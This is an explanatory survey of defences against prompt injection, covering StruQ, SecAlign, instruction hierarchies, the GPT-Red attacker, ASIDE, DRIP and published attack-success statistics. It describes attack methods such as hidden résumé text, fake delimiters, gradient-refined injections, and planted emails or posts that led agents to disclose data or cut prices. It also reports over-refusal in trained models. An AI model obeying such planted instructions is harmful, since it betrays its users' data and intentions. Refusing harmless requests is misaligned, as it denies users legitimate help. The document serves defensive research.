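Barach, an independent researcher, compared filtering with what he calls channel separation for résumé screening. ResumeShield processes a résumé in four stages. It discards text that a reader wouldn't see on the page, removes invisible and lookalike characters, and blanks out phrases that address the screening system. Finally, it puts the remaining text between labelled markers, and the system prompt identifies everything between them as data. Plain delimiters are easy to escape because the untrusted text can include copies of them, so ResumeShield deletes any copies of its markers from the résumé before adding its own.

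Barach generated 104 artificial résumés, of which 32 were clean and 72 contained an injection, hidden in one of eight ways or left visible. Half of the injections used well-known phrasings, and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filter. He counted an attack as successful if the screener obeyed the injection, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the same résumé without the injection, or the verdict improved to the top category.

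| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
| Blanking out suspicious phrases only | 61.1% |
| Discarding hidden text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters, no fence | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |

No language model took part in the experiment that produced these numbers. The screener was a short program that Barach wrote to obey instructions outside the fence and ignore those inside it, so the fence could not fail. Barach acknowledges this and expects the fence to work only partially with a real model, but he maintains that separation would still rank ahead of filtering.

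In AgentDojo tests with a real model, delimiters left 32.1% of attacks working in the worst case, compared with 1.2% for DataFilter. But delimiters did slightly better than the classifier PromptGuard 2, so whether they rank above or below filtering in these tests depends on the filter.

The finding about hidden text depends less on the simulated screener. Barach's detector caught 68 of the 72 injections, and the four it missed were all paraphrases in plain view. Hiding text in a résumé is suspicious whatever the text says, so an applicant who wants to evade the detector has to leave the instruction where a recruiter can read it. The detector raised no false alarms on the 32 clean résumés, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. It also can't yet read PDF or word-processor files.

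### What these methods are good for

Marking and screening are cheap, and a company can add them to a closed model in an afternoon. By Wang and colleagues' estimate, DataFilter adds 3.7% to the cost of running GPT-5.1 and about 0.6 seconds per task. Rules take even less time. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that checks a request in 0.04 milliseconds. It stopped every attack and passed every harmless request, but only on 150 samples that its designers put together themselves. Munirathinam shows that such a score may not hold on new data. A detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style was perfect on his own artificial test set, but caught none of the 30 poisoned documents in a new one.

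Many attackers aren't sophisticated, and even a simple filter will usually stop a candidate who copies a well-known attack phrase into a résumé. Such a filter is worth its overhead, so long as nobody gives the assistant more power because of it.

False alarms matter less if an alert has mild consequences. Barach recommends sending a flagged résumé to a human reviewer instead of rejecting it, and his software leaves a visible note wherever it blanks out a phrase. Ben's assistant could do the same with email. It could also summarise a flagged message as usual but without access to the document search or the mail tool, so the many false alerts would inconvenience Ben very little.

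## Can a model be trained or built to obey only trusted instructions?

Marking and screening do not change the model itself. A provider such as OpenAI can retrain its own models, and a company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can retrain that model too. Training can teach a model to ignore instructions that arrive as data. A deeper change is to encode the distinction between instructions and data in the numbers the model receives for each token.

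### StruQ: two inputs instead of one

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting the idea of parameterised queries from databases to language models. The application supplies a prompt and data as separate inputs, and the model should follow only the instructions in the prompt. StruQ has a front end, ordinary software that assembles the input, and a model fine-tuned to read the result. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

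An outsider can type ordinary delimiters into an email, so StruQ separates the sections of a prompt with reserved tokens. Its front end deletes any string in the data that would turn into a reserved token. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one string from the middle of another can leave a new delimiter behind. It also deletes doubled hash signs, because attacks that used them as imitation delimiters had some success.

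The model has never seen the reserved tokens before, and fine-tuning alone couldn't teach it their embeddings from scratch. Chen and colleagues therefore started each one from the embedding of the ordinary word or symbol it replaced. They then took a public collection of examples, each with an instruction, a good answer and sometimes some data, and prepared it as follows:

- Half of the examples stayed unchanged, to keep the model useful.
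- In a quarter, they added another example's instruction and data to the end of the data.
- In the remaining quarter, they put imitation delimiters and a fake answer before the added instruction, so that the real task looked finished.

Examples without data also stayed unchanged. The target was always an answer to the real instruction. To test the result, they attacked 208 tasks with an injected instruction to print a fixed phrase:

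| Attack | Llama-7B, no defence | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, no defence | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Injection refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Injection refined with the model's own gradients (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack still worked more than half the time. It needs a copy of the model to search for a string of odd characters that makes the model more likely to obey an injected instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training injections were too generic because they were unrelated to the task they interrupted. When a language model refined the injections, 68% of those it wrote against StruQ were closely related to the real instruction.

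### SecAlign: training on the wrong answer too

StruQ's training makes the correct answer more likely but never shows the model examples of wrong answers to avoid. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this is StruQ's main weakness. In a spam filter with two possible outputs, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. But a language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*ᴸ possible answers of length *L*, so making the correct answer more likely may do little to lower the probability of a particular wrong one.

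SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data contains a description of a test for prime numbers, followed by an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to write these pairs by hand, because the injected question and the rejected answer both come from another example in the collection, where that answer is correct.

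The method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), an existing technique for training a model to prefer one answer to another. It minimises this loss:

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

- *x* is the input, including the injection.
- *y*₊ is the answer that ignores the injection, and *y*₋ is the answer that obeys it.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
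- β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to the copy.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two terms grows.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½, about 0.69. Suppose training leaves *y*₊ as likely as before but lowers the log-probability of *y*₋ by 20. The gap is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. In experiments with Llama-7B, the average log-probability of *y*₋, the answer that obeys the injected instruction, was about −140 after StruQ's training and about −300 after SecAlign's.

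The strongest attack that Chen and colleagues tried succeeded 97% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. SecAlign's training did not include such attacks, and it did not appear to make ordinary answers worse. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later reported breaking fine-tuned defences with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

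SecAlign's effect on usefulness also looked different when researchers tested agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a 70-billion-parameter model and found that the model could no longer do much of the work agents are used for. They traced this loss to two causes.

In training, SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, whoever had written it. In an agent, the user's request comes after the instructions in the system prompt, so the model could ignore it too. In one test, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign therefore puts about half of the injections before the data.

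The other cause was that the training answers came from an old OpenAI model, and imitating them pulled the model towards an outdated style. Meta-SecAlign uses the original model's answers instead. For *y*₊, the model answers the task with no injection present, and for *y*₋ it answers the injected instruction alone. The model can produce both answers even if it has no resistance to injection.

The paper compares versions of Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks used to test DataFilter:

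| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Injections always at the end, model's own answers | 15.5% | 0% |
| Varied positions, old OpenAI model's answers | 15.5% | 0% |
| Varied positions, GPT-5's answers | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Varied positions, model's own answers (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The two versions with no successful attacks also failed most of their ordinary tasks, so their security scores mean little. The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is harder to explain, because nothing in the training teaches a model to use tools. The original model may have had trouble with something particular to this test. Meta-SecAlign completed 59.5% of web-navigation tasks, slightly fewer than the original model's 62.2%. Chen and colleagues describe their model as an initial step and don't claim to have solved prompt injection.

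### From two parts to a hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign divide the input into instructions and data, but a deployed chatbot receives instructions from several sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the chatbots of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now obsolete, to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results.

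A lower-ranked instruction isn't always an attack. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should comply. Wallace and colleagues called such instructions aligned, and they called instructions that oppose the higher-ranked ones, or have nothing to do with them, misaligned. They made training examples for both:

- For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. The target was the answer to the whole request.
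- For misaligned instructions, the target was usually the answer the model would have given if it had never seen them. Where no such answer made sense, the target was a refusal.

The researchers counted every instruction found in web pages or tool results as misaligned. Training improved the model's resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%, and also improved its resistance to kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. But the trained model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

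Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current ranking a precise form. The software model behind it works down the list from system to developer, user and tool. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that remain acceptable after applying the instructions of the higher roles, and let *C*ᵢ be the set that satisfies role *i*. Then:

- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap
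- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

Suppose the developer forbids the chatbot to reveal a PIN and the user asks for an answer in French. A response can satisfy both, so the chatbot answers in French. If a web page then contains an instruction to reveal the PIN, the chatbot ignores it, because no response could follow it and still obey the developer.

Taken literally, this rule doesn't protect Ben. He asked for a summary of his mail, and the outsider asked for the salary file in an email. A single response could do both, so the two instructions don't conflict unless the developers have forbidden sending salary files out of the company. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a tool result as misaligned. The ranking separates instructions from data only if it includes an extra rule of this kind.

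### IH-Challenge: scripts as graders

OpenAI trains the hierarchy with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a summary of the IH-Challenge work, gives the example of a maths tutor chatbot. The developer tells it to help without giving away the answer, and the student asks for just the answer.

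Grading even this simple conflict is difficult, because someone has to decide when a hint becomes an answer. A second language model can act as judge, but it makes mistakes, and the model in training may learn to exploit them. When the instructions are complicated, a model may score low because it couldn't do the task, even though it ranked the instructions correctly. A model can also score well on tests of keeping secrets by refusing any request that mentions a password.

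Guo and colleagues therefore chose tasks that are easy to do and easy to check. For example, a system message might require the word "kiwi" in every answer, and a short Python script can check for it. Each task starts as a skeleton with a high-ranking instruction, a script that grades the answer, and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. The attacker can write only in the blank space, so the script stays valid whatever the attack is. A language model writes the skeletons, along with some answers that should pass and some that should fail. The researchers keep only the skeletons whose scripts grade these answers correctly, then review them by hand.

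The attacks don't come from a fixed list. A second model without safety training fills the blank space while the first model, the defender, is learning:

1. The attacker reads the high-ranking instruction and proposes a message that might make the defender break it.
2. Software puts the message into the skeleton, gets the defender's answer and runs the script.
3. The attacker sees the result and revises its message, up to a fixed number of attempts.
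4. The defender answers the final version several times, and training reinforces the answers that passed.

The attacker's parameters never change. Its messages still become harder over time, because it tests them against a defender that keeps improving.

One group of tasks targets over-refusal by counting a refusal as a failure. For example, a system message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential, and the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the share of harmless requests handled properly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

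They applied the full training to GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's own injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injection | 88% | 91% |
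| Harmless requests from the same kinds of task | 79% | 100% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained as helpful as before. This suggests that training on toy conflicts carries over to tasks that a script couldn't grade. However, most of the benchmarks test conflicts between user and system messages. Only two test planted instructions. One is a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI wrote itself, on which the model got a perfect score, and the other is a public test, on which it gained three points. In chat, the preference rate against o1 fell by five points, and a separate score for user preference fell by six. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, but OpenAI's summary puts the chat results under the heading "No capability regressions".

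They also paid 127 people to attack the models, with an extra reward for success. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 against 33). Having a second copy of GPT-5-Mini-R check the answers reduced the 11.7% to 7.1%. In another experiment, they held GPT-5-Mini-R fixed and trained an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, so GPT-5-Mini-R's training had made successful attacks harder to find but had not eliminated them.

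The training also made some simpler defences less useful. Sandwiching made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With GPT-5-Mini-R, sandwiching and similar additions either improved robustness slightly but reduced capability by a larger amount, or reduced both. A developer who adopts a better-trained model should therefore retest old safeguards before keeping them.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the ranking with preference training. It uses five ranks and a variant of SecAlign's loss that penalizes violations according to their severity. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules is a worse failure than a clash between two neighbouring ranks.

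### GPT-Red: training an attacker as well

Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if attacker and defender trained at the same time. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described an attacker model trained this way through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. The attacker and a varied group of defenders work through realistic scenarios. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.

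GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful injection. A defender earns one for both resisting the attack and completing its original task, since otherwise it could earn rewards by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. An early version discovered a new kind of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning.

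After training GPT-Red in self-play against defenders that are separate from the models it sells, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way since GPT-5.3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. This is to be expected after training on them, and it doesn't establish how well the model resists attackers who use other methods.

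OpenAI acknowledges that a model can appear safer by refusing more or by becoming less capable. It says it ran general capability tests and a set of tasks designed to reveal over-refusal, and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it gives no figures. For IH-Challenge, it did publish scores on harmless requests, which show that training on hard cases alone made the model refuse too much.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because training deliberately gave it malicious abilities. The company wants its products to gain resistance to attacks without giving others access to the attacker. GPT-Red's attacks can work on real systems too. Given a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it refined its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the real machine to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. But keeping GPT-Red internal also prevents outside researchers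 from running it against other defences or checking how varied its attacks are.

### ASIDE: rotating the data

All the training so far leaves instructions and data with the same token embeddings. ASIDE changes the embeddings themselves. If *e* is the ordinary embedding of a token, the model receives:

- *e*, if the token belongs to an instruction
- *Re*, if it belongs to data

*R* is a fixed 90-degree rotation that takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (−*x*₂, *x*₁). Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and "send" were (3, 1). In Ben's request it would stay (3, 1), while in the email it would become (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at a right angle to the original. If "file" were (2, 2), it would become (−2, 2) in the email. The dot product, which measures how similar the two words are, is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 before the rotation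 and (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 2 = 8 after it, so the rotation preserves the relations between words within the email.

A fixed rotation adds no parameters, whereas learning a second set of embeddings for data would double the number of parameters in the embedding layer and require a lot of text with roles marked. The model still has to learn what the rotation means, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 52,000 examples with instructions and data, none of which contained an attack.

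They compared ASIDE with a standard model trained on the same examples, with special tokens around each part and a prompt explaining which part to obey. They also tested instructional segment embedding (ISE), a method from 2024 that adds a learned list of numbers to every token of a given role. Where ASIDE turns the embedding, ISE shifts it. The table gives the separation score described earlier:

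| Model | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Models with ASIDE mostly stayed as useful as before, although on one measure Mistral 7B carried out only 25.3% of instructions, down from 45.0%. Attacks succeeded less often, even though the models weren't trained against them. Averaged over six models, the success rate of injections in ordinary text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On StruQ's attacks it fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%, and from 45% to 36% when the injections were placed differently.

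Two experiments help explain how the rotation works. In the first, Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, the classifiers were perfect from the beginning, whereas with the standard model they took several layers to become reliable. ISE also started out perfect, but its advantage disappeared in later layers. In the second, they removed the rotation from the embeddings of a planted instruction's tokens and changed nothing else. The model obeyed the instruction nearly twice as often, so the rotation itself caused some of the resistance.

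With ASIDE, the model still obeyed some of the planted instructions, even though the roles were perfectly separable at the start. ASIDE gives the model a clear signal about where a token came from, but nothing forces the later layers to use it. The training examples gave the model little reason to learn to do so, because none of them put an instruction in the data and rewarded the model for ignoring it. Preference training could teach this, and Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with other defences, but they haven't tested the combination.

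### DRIP: learning which words to change

Liu, Lin and Dong (2025), in *DRIP*, object that SecAlign's preferred answers come from the data *without* the injection, so the model learns to act as if the injected sentence didn't exist. If Ben wants an email translated into French and the email asks for the capital of France, the assistant should translate the question rather than answer it or leave it out. DRIP trains the model to carry out the real instruction on all the data, including any part that looks like an instruction.

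It makes two changes to the architecture. The first adjusts the embedding *e* of each data token:

*e*′ = *e* + (*eW* + *b*)

*W* is a learned matrix and *b* is a learned list of numbers. DRIP's adjustment depends on the token, whereas ISE adds the same numbers, and ASIDE applies the same rotation, to every data token. After training, DRIP made its largest adjustments near the start of the data and around phrases such as "ignore" or "disregard".

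The other change affects the output. Before choosing each word, the model normally relies on a final list of numbers, *h*_out, which reflects everything it has read. DRIP averages this with *h*_instr, the corresponding numbers at the last token of the instruction:

*h*′ = ½*h*_out + ½*h*_instr

These models process text from left to right, so if the instruction comes first, *h*_instr can't contain anything from the email that follows. An attacker therefore can't influence that half of the average, however carefully they word the email. The protection is weaker in a long conversation. If Ben asks a new question at ten, the model has already processed the email from nine, which can influence *h*_instr too.

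DRIP uses the same kind of preference loss as SecAlign, but adds examples in which the injected instructions appear as legitimate requests, so the model can't learn to distrust the wording itself. Liu and colleagues report that DRIP gave a Llama model with eight billion parameters a separation score of 80.9%, compared with 31.9% for SecAlign, and kept answer quality nearly the same as the original model's. The GCG attack succeeded against DRIP 1.1% of the time. That rate rose to 62.8% without the averaging step and to 69.9% without the added examples.

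GCG succeeded more than 66% of the time against every other defence they tested, including SecAlign, whose own developers had measured a success rate of at most 8% for their strongest attack on similar models. The gap probably comes from differences in how the teams trained the models and ran the attacks, so neither figure is a dependable estimate of how well SecAlign resists attacks.

ISE scored 18.4% for separation on Llama and zero on Mistral. Its answers to ordinary questions were so poor that the training had probably failed. When Liu and colleagues replaced DRIP's token-by-token adjustment with a single learned shift much like ISE's, separation rose to 90.1%, though answer quality dropped from 83.9% to 76.7%. Shifting all data by the same amount can evidently work with the right training.

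DRIP doesn't completely stop injected text from influencing the answer. In one test, the model had to write a pun, and the data contained a question about what beds are for. The model didn't answer the question, but its pun was about sleep.

### Who supplies the labels?

ASIDE, ISE and DRIP rely on the application's developers to label which tokens are data before the model starts reading. With ASIDE, the application passes the input as a list of pieces, each labelled "instruction" or "data". In Ben's case, the software labels what he types as an instruction and everything it fetches from the mailbox as data. The model receives the labels as a row of zeros and ones, separate from the tokens, so nothing the outsider writes in the email can change them.

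This is an advantage over markers inside the text, but the defence now depends on the application labelling text correctly. If developers paste a retrieved document into the same message as Ben's question and label the whole message as an instruction, ASIDE leaves the document unrotated and treats an order planted in it the same way as his request. The same mistake undermines models trained on roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes the model give more weight to whatever carries a privileged label, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement. The Meta-SecAlign paper assumes that the agent knows how far to trust each input, and says this is true in most cases where the untrusted text comes from outside.

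The assistant's own words are harder to label. Suppose it summarises the outsider's email at nine and repeats part of the planted order. At ten, that summary is part of its input. Labelling the summary as an instruction would mark the outsider's order as trusted. It would be safer to label it as data, but the assistant might then also stop following plans it had made for Ben. Zverev and colleagues avoided this problem by testing ASIDE only on single exchanges, and they leave longer conversations to future work.

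Two labels may also be too few for a file like Ben's year-end checklist, whose steps he wants the assistant to follow. Zverev and colleagues note that more rotations could represent more ranks, though they haven't tried it. The application would still have to decide which rank to give the checklist, and it could base that decision only on Ben's request and a reliable record of who wrote the file.

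## How well do current models resist attackers who keep trying?

AI companies now publish injection test results for many of their new models, usually in a system card, the testing and safety report that accompanies a release. In tests published in 2026, attackers' success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 0% to 27%. These figures can all be right because the tests use different attacks, allow different numbers of attempts and count success differently.

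### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the agent scores for DataFilter and Meta-SecAlign, simulates a workplace chat, a bank, an office and a travel service. In each attacked run, the user gives the agent a task in one of these settings, and an attacker plants a second task in the result of a tool call. Separate checks then determine whether the agent completed each task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of all attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. It also measures utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task, and benign utility, the same share for runs without an attack.

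An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, or neither. Suppose that in 100 attacked runs it completes only the user's task 60 times, both tasks 10 times, only the attacker's 5 times, and neither 25 times. The attack success rate is 15% and utility under attack is 70%. The 25 runs where the agent completed neither task, perhaps because it became suspicious and stopped, still count as security successes for the defence.

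AgentDojo's original attacks are static. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) consider such benchmarks saturated, meaning that the best models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. They also object that the planted tasks are explicitly malicious. A model might refuse to send a stranger money because it recognises theft, yet follow a planted instruction that looks harmless. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can therefore come from general caution as well as from instruction-data separation.

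### One attempt or two hundred

When a test allows repeated attempts, researchers can measure success per attempt, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, or per scenario, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If a tester makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and ten of the 100 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario is also 10% if all the successes came in one scenario, but 100% if each scenario had one success.

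Anthropic published results for up to 200 attack attempts when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In these tests, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

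If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.178, that gives 79% after eight attempts, and the chance that all 200 attempts would fail is about one in 10¹⁷. In fact, all 200 failed in about a fifth of the cases. Tests by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents, show the same pattern. The table uses its results for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

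| Model | One attempt | More attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost exactly 100% |

The gap arises because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If each attempt on scenario *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the share of scenarios broken after *n* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success in every one of 100 scenarios, attackers will break about 99 of them within 20 attempts. If instead 20 scenarios always break and the other 80 never do, the first attempt still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but further attempts add nothing. Real models lie between these extremes. For Opus 4.5,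 assuming independent attempts predicts the result after ten attempts fairly well. By the hundredth, attackers have broken most of the easy scenarios, and the rest are much harder.

In most of the scenarios where Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts, each attempt probably had less than a 1% chance of succeeding, even though the average was 17.8%. With a 1% chance per attempt, a scenario would withstand 200 attempts only 13% of the time. A company can't infer much from the 17.8% average about its own assistant, which may be much easier or much harder to attack.

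Resistance also depends on the type of work. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. On the graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1% with safeguards on.

Where one attacker fails, another can succeed. OpenAI recreated a set of scenarios from a Gray Swan competition and compared people with GPT-Red, an attacker model it trained through self-play. Both attacked GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red's training had not included the scenarios or the goals. People succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so most of the scenarios that people failed to break were vulnerable to an attacker OpenAI could build within a year.

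### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for known attacks hidden in the output of connectors, which link a model to services such as a mailbox. GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship model, scored 100%, up from 64.9% for GPT-5.1. It scored 91.0% on stronger versions aimed at search and function calls.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released in September, drops both tests because, according to OpenAI, recent models had saturated them. That is true of the connector test, but in the last published results for the search and function-calling test, GPT-5.6 models scored between 89.7% and 94.6%, so they still failed it fairly often.

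OpenAI now relies on two tests that use GPT-Red, one for direct injection and one for indirect injection, the kind in the outsider's email. In both, the attacker controls one message, and OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the direct attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks, down from 3.77%, which appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

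Both companies also use attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. OpenAI's version has 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Anthropic tests browser agents separately. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, in any of 129 scenarios. The main figures are:

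| Test | What counts as a success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct (OpenAI) | Each successful attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05%, GPT-6 Astra 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect (OpenAI) | Each successful attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, as reported by OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%, GPT-6 Astra 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, as reported by Anthropic | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%, Claude Opus 5 2.0% |
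| Browser agents (Anthropic) | An attack that works in one of 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 0% |

The table's figures for Astra (0.21%) and Opus 5 (2.0%) aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single attempt and the second is for 15. The two Gray Swan results aren't comparable either, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. The companies may have used different attacks, settings or safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, and safeguards can change a result greatly. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an earlier browser agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

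Comparisons within one row are safer. On Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test, Opus 5 beat every model from other companies. The best of those, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 16.5%. Astra did not exist at the time, but if it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by the same proportion there as in OpenAI's version, it would score about 6%, still worse than Opus 5. This is only a guess, because the improvement might not carry over.

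The rows for OpenAI's models also suggest that OpenAI's own test overstates its progress. At the rates GPT-Red achieved in the indirect test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 44% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% of the time against Astra, a fourteenfold drop. On Gray Swan's attacks, the drop was only about threefold. OpenAI trained both Astra and GPT-5.6 against automated attackers like GPT-Red, which may explain the difference.

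The zero attack success rate for browser agents also needs careful interpretation. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all the situations an agent might meet, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher still against attackers, because they don't choose their scenarios at random.

OpenAI lists another of its tests under alignment instead of prompt injection, but the test looks much like an indirect attack. An agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board full of posts that urge it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. When GPT-5.6 Sol found the board, it did what the posts asked in 52% of samples, while Astra never followed them. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate isn't typical of ordinary use. But Sol resisted about 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, so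 a good score on one kind of planted text doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

Companies don't always use the flagship model. In late September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, to the Astra card and reported substantial improvements over its predecessor on both injection tests. On the message board, GPT-6 Sol followed the posts in 11% of samples. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that it resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, but takes the indirect figure from a blog's analysis of the card. If that figure is right, GPT-6 Sol fails on 2.87% of indirect attacks, about a quarter less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly 14 times as often as Astra.

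Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic announced two more models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

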